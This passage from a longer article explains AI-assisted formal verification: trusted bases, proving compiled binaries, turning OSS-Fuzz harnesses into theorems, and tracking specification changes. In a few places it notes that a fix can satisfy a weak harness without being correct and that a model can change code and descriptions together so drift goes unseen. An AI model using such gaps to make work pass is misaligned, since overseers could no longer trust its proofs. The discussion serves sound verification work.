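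Locking works best when the locked part is small. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind verified libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol behind the messaging app Signal. An agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then worked on the proofs autonomously, and the system accepted only proofs that Lean's kernel had checked against the approved specification. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof. These rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including the specifications and a model of the processor, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. This leaves people much less to review, but 26,000 lines of cryptographic definitions and processor semantics are still far more than most reviewers will read closely.

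A lock also preserves any mistake in the approved statement. If the approved contract for `Max` describes the minimum, comparator will accept only a proof about the minimum. A project therefore needs a way for the prover to flag a suspected mistake in the statement. In the liblzma project, agents could propose a change to a contract, but only a person could make it.

The last of the four questions concerns the kernel, which can be wrong. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) announced the July 2026 repair of an error that could make the kernel accept an invalid proof. Lean stores each proof as an object that another program can check, on another machine if necessary, as Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, explains that people use several checkers in the hope that a bug in one will not be in the others. A public comparison site for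 Lean checkers now has 36. Breitner also created con-leche, a formally verified checker. When an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

### From the proof to the running program

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything the proof doesn't check but that must be right for it to mean what it seems to mean. For a mathematical theorem, it consists mainly of the statement, the definitions, the axioms and the kernel. For a program, it can also include the compiler, the operating system, the processor and any unverified code that the program calls.

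Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for faults in this part of three systems: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. All three coordinate several computers over a network, and all three had machine-checked proofs. By reading the code and testing it, the researchers found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
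| Unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and disk | 11 |
| Specifications | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

The researchers found no mistakes in the verified protocols themselves. One bug in Chapar arose because the proof assumed that the network would never deliver the same message twice. The network could do so, and the duplicate could leave the computers with inconsistent data. Three of the bugs were in specifications, including IronFleet's, which did not require each request to be executed only once. Because most of the bugs were at the border between verified and unverified code, the researchers built tests for that border, which could find 13 of the 16. The study covered only three research prototypes, so the counts are not a general rate. But nine years later the attack on lean-zip had a similar outcome, with one fault in an unverified module and the other in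 the Lean runtime.

There are several ways to make the gap between proof and program smaller. Each leaves something to trust:

| Method | What a reader still has to trust |
|---|---|
| Prove the compiled program | The models of the processor and the operating system |
| Prove the source, then use a verified compiler | The definition of the source language, and the same models |
| Generate the program from the verified source | The translator and the runtime |
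| Prove that the source is equivalent to a simpler model | The definition of the source language, and the compiler |
| Run the model and the program on the same inputs | That the inputs would reveal any difference |

**Verifying the compiled program.** Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, argues for verifying the *binary*, the machine instructions that the processor executes. A compiler bug can't invalidate such a proof, because the proof is about the compiler's output. The approach also works for any programming language, including hand-written machine code. Chaudhuri and colleagues also verified libsignal this way, for the AArch64 instruction set and without modifying the code.

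This makes the proof much longer. In Leip's project, glibc, a standard Linux library, runs a lot of code before the program itself starts, including a routine that compares two pieces of text. The version glibc selects for the project's processor has 316 instructions with 45 jumps. A simpler library, compiled for a simpler processor called RISC-V, does the same job in 14 instructions with 4 jumps.

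The theorem also has conditions that a summary could easily omit. It assumes that the processor is the same model as the one in the developers' test machine, that Linux grants every request for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It guarantees that every run that reaches the main part of the program ends in a specified way, but it allows a run to crash or get stuck during start-up, as long as the program does nothing forbidden before that. These conditions are all part of the specification, so an auditor has to read them along with the main claim.

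zkSecurity describes the option of verifying a C program and then compiling it with CompCert, a compiler proven to produce output that behaves like its input. Without a verified compiler, developers can have a proof assistant translate a verified program into an ordinary language. The translator and the runtime then both belong to the trusted base, and lean-zip's memory error was in the runtime.

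**Connecting a model to existing code.** Many projects begin by proving theorems about a simplified model. These theorems establish nothing about the real program until someone connects it to the model. The strongest connection is a proof that the model and the real code always behave the same way. If that proof would take too much work, a tester can run both on the same inputs and compare the results. Tolmach and Klaus recommend using formal models as references for fuzzing in this way. If an LLM's Lean version of a TypeScript program lacks an error path, the comparison will reveal the omission only when an input triggers that error.

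A model can be useful even without a reliable link to the code. Tolmach and Klaus describe how Boris Cherny, who leads the coding tool Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude formalize a software kit in Lean and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. A developer can check each bug directly in the original program. Finding no further bugs in the model would be much weaker evidence about the program, because the model might not match it.

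### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

The October 2026 study by Anthropic and Theorem deals with both problems at once. It proves the binary, and it takes the specification from tests that people had already written. To see how this works, suppose `Max` were a C function on a list of bytes. A fuzz harness for it might be:

```c
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
  if (size == 0) return 0;
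  uint8_t m = max(data, size);
  for (size_t i = 0; i < size; i++)
    assert(data[i] <= m);
  return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer reports a bug if the program crashes or an assertion fails. The project took harnesses from OSS-Fuzz, Google's program for continually fuzzing open-source software, and compiled each one together with the library it tests. It then turned the expected outcome into a theorem for Claude to prove in Rocq: the program exits normally on every input under 64 megabytes. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports finished proofs for 239 harnesses, totaling about 180 million lines. OpenNET's Russian-language report, *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), describes binaries of about 18,000 instructions, with roughly 33 lines of proof per instruction. According to EconoTimes, the work took a few weeks.

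The failed proofs were useful too. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed. One was a buffer overflow (a write past the end of a block of memory) in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Fuzzing can miss such an error for years if only a few inputs trigger it, whereas a proof has to account for every possible input.

Reusing the harnesses limits drift for several reasons. People wrote them before anyone planned a proof, so nobody had a motive to make them easy to prove. A program converted them into formal statements automatically, so Claude couldn't choose a more convenient claim. Developers had also already run the harnesses on a very large number of inputs and would have noticed if one rejected correct behaviour. The main requirement, that a library shouldn't crash on any input, leaves little room for misunderstanding, unlike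 a request to "remove duplicates", which has at least two reasonable meanings.

The guarantee is still narrower than "these libraries are safe", because the modelled program is single-threaded and has a fixed amount of memory. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage Leip quotes, that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors with glibc. Their computers therefore execute different instructions from the RISC-V ones in the proofs. The limit on input size also excludes some real faults. If a library counts bytes in a 32-bit number, the count overflows only after about four billion bytes, far beyond the 64-megabyte limit.

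Where Claude fixed a library in order to prove it, the theorem covers the fixed version, so people who use the original aren't protected until they update. A fix can also satisfy the harness without being right. If `libexpat` rejected every XML file immediately, it would never overflow a buffer, and a harness that ignores the result would still exit normally. Anthropic published the proofs for targets that needed no code changes, so outsiders at least have a set without these problems. It also published its specifications for targets it couldn't prove and invited others to check the work independently.

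The largest omission is the correctness of the results. In the harness for `Max`, the assertion guarantees that no element exceeds the result. It doesn't require the result to be in the list, so a function that always returns 255, the largest possible byte, would satisfy the theorem. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that *logic bugs*, which break the unwritten rules of how software should work, rarely cause the kinds of failure that automated tools detect. For instance, a program can let one customer read another's invoices without crashing. The paper describes four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, of which the simplest was the most successful.

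A stronger specification has to come from something other than the harness. OpenNET reports that, in the same project, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib implementation conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the format. That theorem covers the content of the output, but somebody first had to translate the standard into logic, and a mistake in that translation could go unnoticed.

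### When the program or the specification changes

A proof applies to one version of a program. This is especially strict for proofs about binaries, because compiling the same source with a newer compiler can produce different instructions, which the old theorem doesn't cover. An update can affect even a mathematical proof that nobody edits. When Artificial Wasteland ran its 26 files through the latest version of Lean, two no longer compiled. Eight theorems in the other files now listed `Classical.choice` among their axioms, because a library fact they relied on had acquired a different proof. The theorems still meant the same thing, but a project that forbids `Classical.choice` would have broken its own policy without any change to its own code.

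The remedy is to recheck everything after every change, including the slow modules. The false claim that the ML-KEM library was fully verified survived because the default build skipped some of them. Rechecking used to create a lot of work, because a small edit to the code could break proofs that then took days to repair. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, recalls that the seL4 team spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and had to structure the proofs so that they would be easier to update after a code change. Langley expects language models to make such planning much less important. In theory, once a statement is correct, any valid proof of it will do, so a model can throw away a broken proof and write another.

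This makes the specification the part that reviewers need to follow from version to version. A tool for reviewing changes could leave out the proofs, which may differ by thousands of lines, and show every edit to a contract, a definition or an axiom. It could also use a verifier to sort the edits, by testing whether the new contract is at least as strong as the old one. If the verifier can prove that it is, nobody who relied on the old contract has lost anything. If it can't, a person should look. Here are some edits to the contract for `Max`:

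| Edit | At least as strong as before? |
|---|---|
| Add `ensures s[0] <= m` | Yes, and it adds nothing, since it follows from the old guarantees |
| Delete `ensures m in s` | No, because the result may now be outside the list |
| Add `requires \|s\| < 1000` | No, because longer lists have lost their guarantee |
| Make `IsMax` ignore the last element | No, although the contract's text is unchanged |

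The comparison must expand definitions such as `IsMax` in both versions, or it will miss the last edit. A weaker contract isn't always a mistake. If the user has decided that sensor readings above 6 are faults, the old guarantee that no element exceeds the result must be removed. Only the user can confirm that decision, so the record of the change should include the reason and the approver's name.

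Zhang, Lu and colleagues built a maintenance system around reviews of this kind, for specifications in ordinary language. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reading Code to Reading Spec*, call it PROOF, short for "Provable Representation of Original Functionality", but it doesn't produce formal proofs. A language model reads existing code and writes a structured description of each function, with fields for its purpose, inputs and outputs, dependencies, side effects and errors. To test the descriptions, a model rebuilds the code from them without seeing the original, and the system runs the project's existing tests on the result. *Fidelity* is the share of the tests passed by the original code that the rebuilt code also passes:

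> Fidelity = (tests that both versions pass) / (tests that the original passes)

When someone requests a change, the system finds the affected descriptions and proposes edits to them. An engineer reads and approves the edits before a model changes the code. In one example, adding a unique identifier to each web request in Flask, a Python web framework, took three small edits to descriptions, each paired with a change to the code.

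Zhang and colleagues tested the rebuilding step on three Python projects, using Claude 5 Sonnet:

| Project | Lines of code | Fidelity at first attempt | After one repair round | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flask | 9,502 | 84.9% | 97.6% | 100% |
| Seaborn | 29,224 | 83.5% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Pytest | 37,770 | 0% | 91.2% | 96.8% |

Pytest scored zero because a few errors in how the parts fit together made almost all the tests fail, which doesn't mean that every function was wrong. The three other systems in the comparison also scored close to zero on their first attempts. The repair rounds use the failed tests to correct both the code and the descriptions, so the later scores partly measure how well the system fits those tests. The first attempt is a better guide to how much the descriptions alone contained, but its score also depends on the model. On Seaborn, GPT-5.5 reached only 55.7%.

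After many edits, the descriptions may no longer match the code. To measure this, the system writes fresh descriptions from the current code and compares their fidelity with that of the existing ones:

> Drift = fidelity of fresh descriptions − fidelity of existing descriptions

Zhang and colleagues propose measuring drift as the difference between the scores of fresh descriptions and existing ones. If fresh descriptions scored 98% and the existing ones 91%, the drift would be 7 percentage points, and a developer could decide to replace the old descriptions. The paper's experiments don't follow a project through a series of edits, so how quickly drift builds up is unknown.

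The measure also compares the descriptions only with the code. If a model misunderstands a request and changes both to match its misunderstanding, the drift is zero. Replacing the old descriptions can do harm, because they may be the last record of what the code was supposed to do. If someone accidentally deletes a permission check, the old description still mentions it, but a new one would not. The only safeguard is the engineer who approves each edit, who has to compare the new text with both the original request and the code. Seaborn's descriptions total about 127,000 words, more than most people will read, so in practice the engineer concentrates on the passages the system marks as changed.
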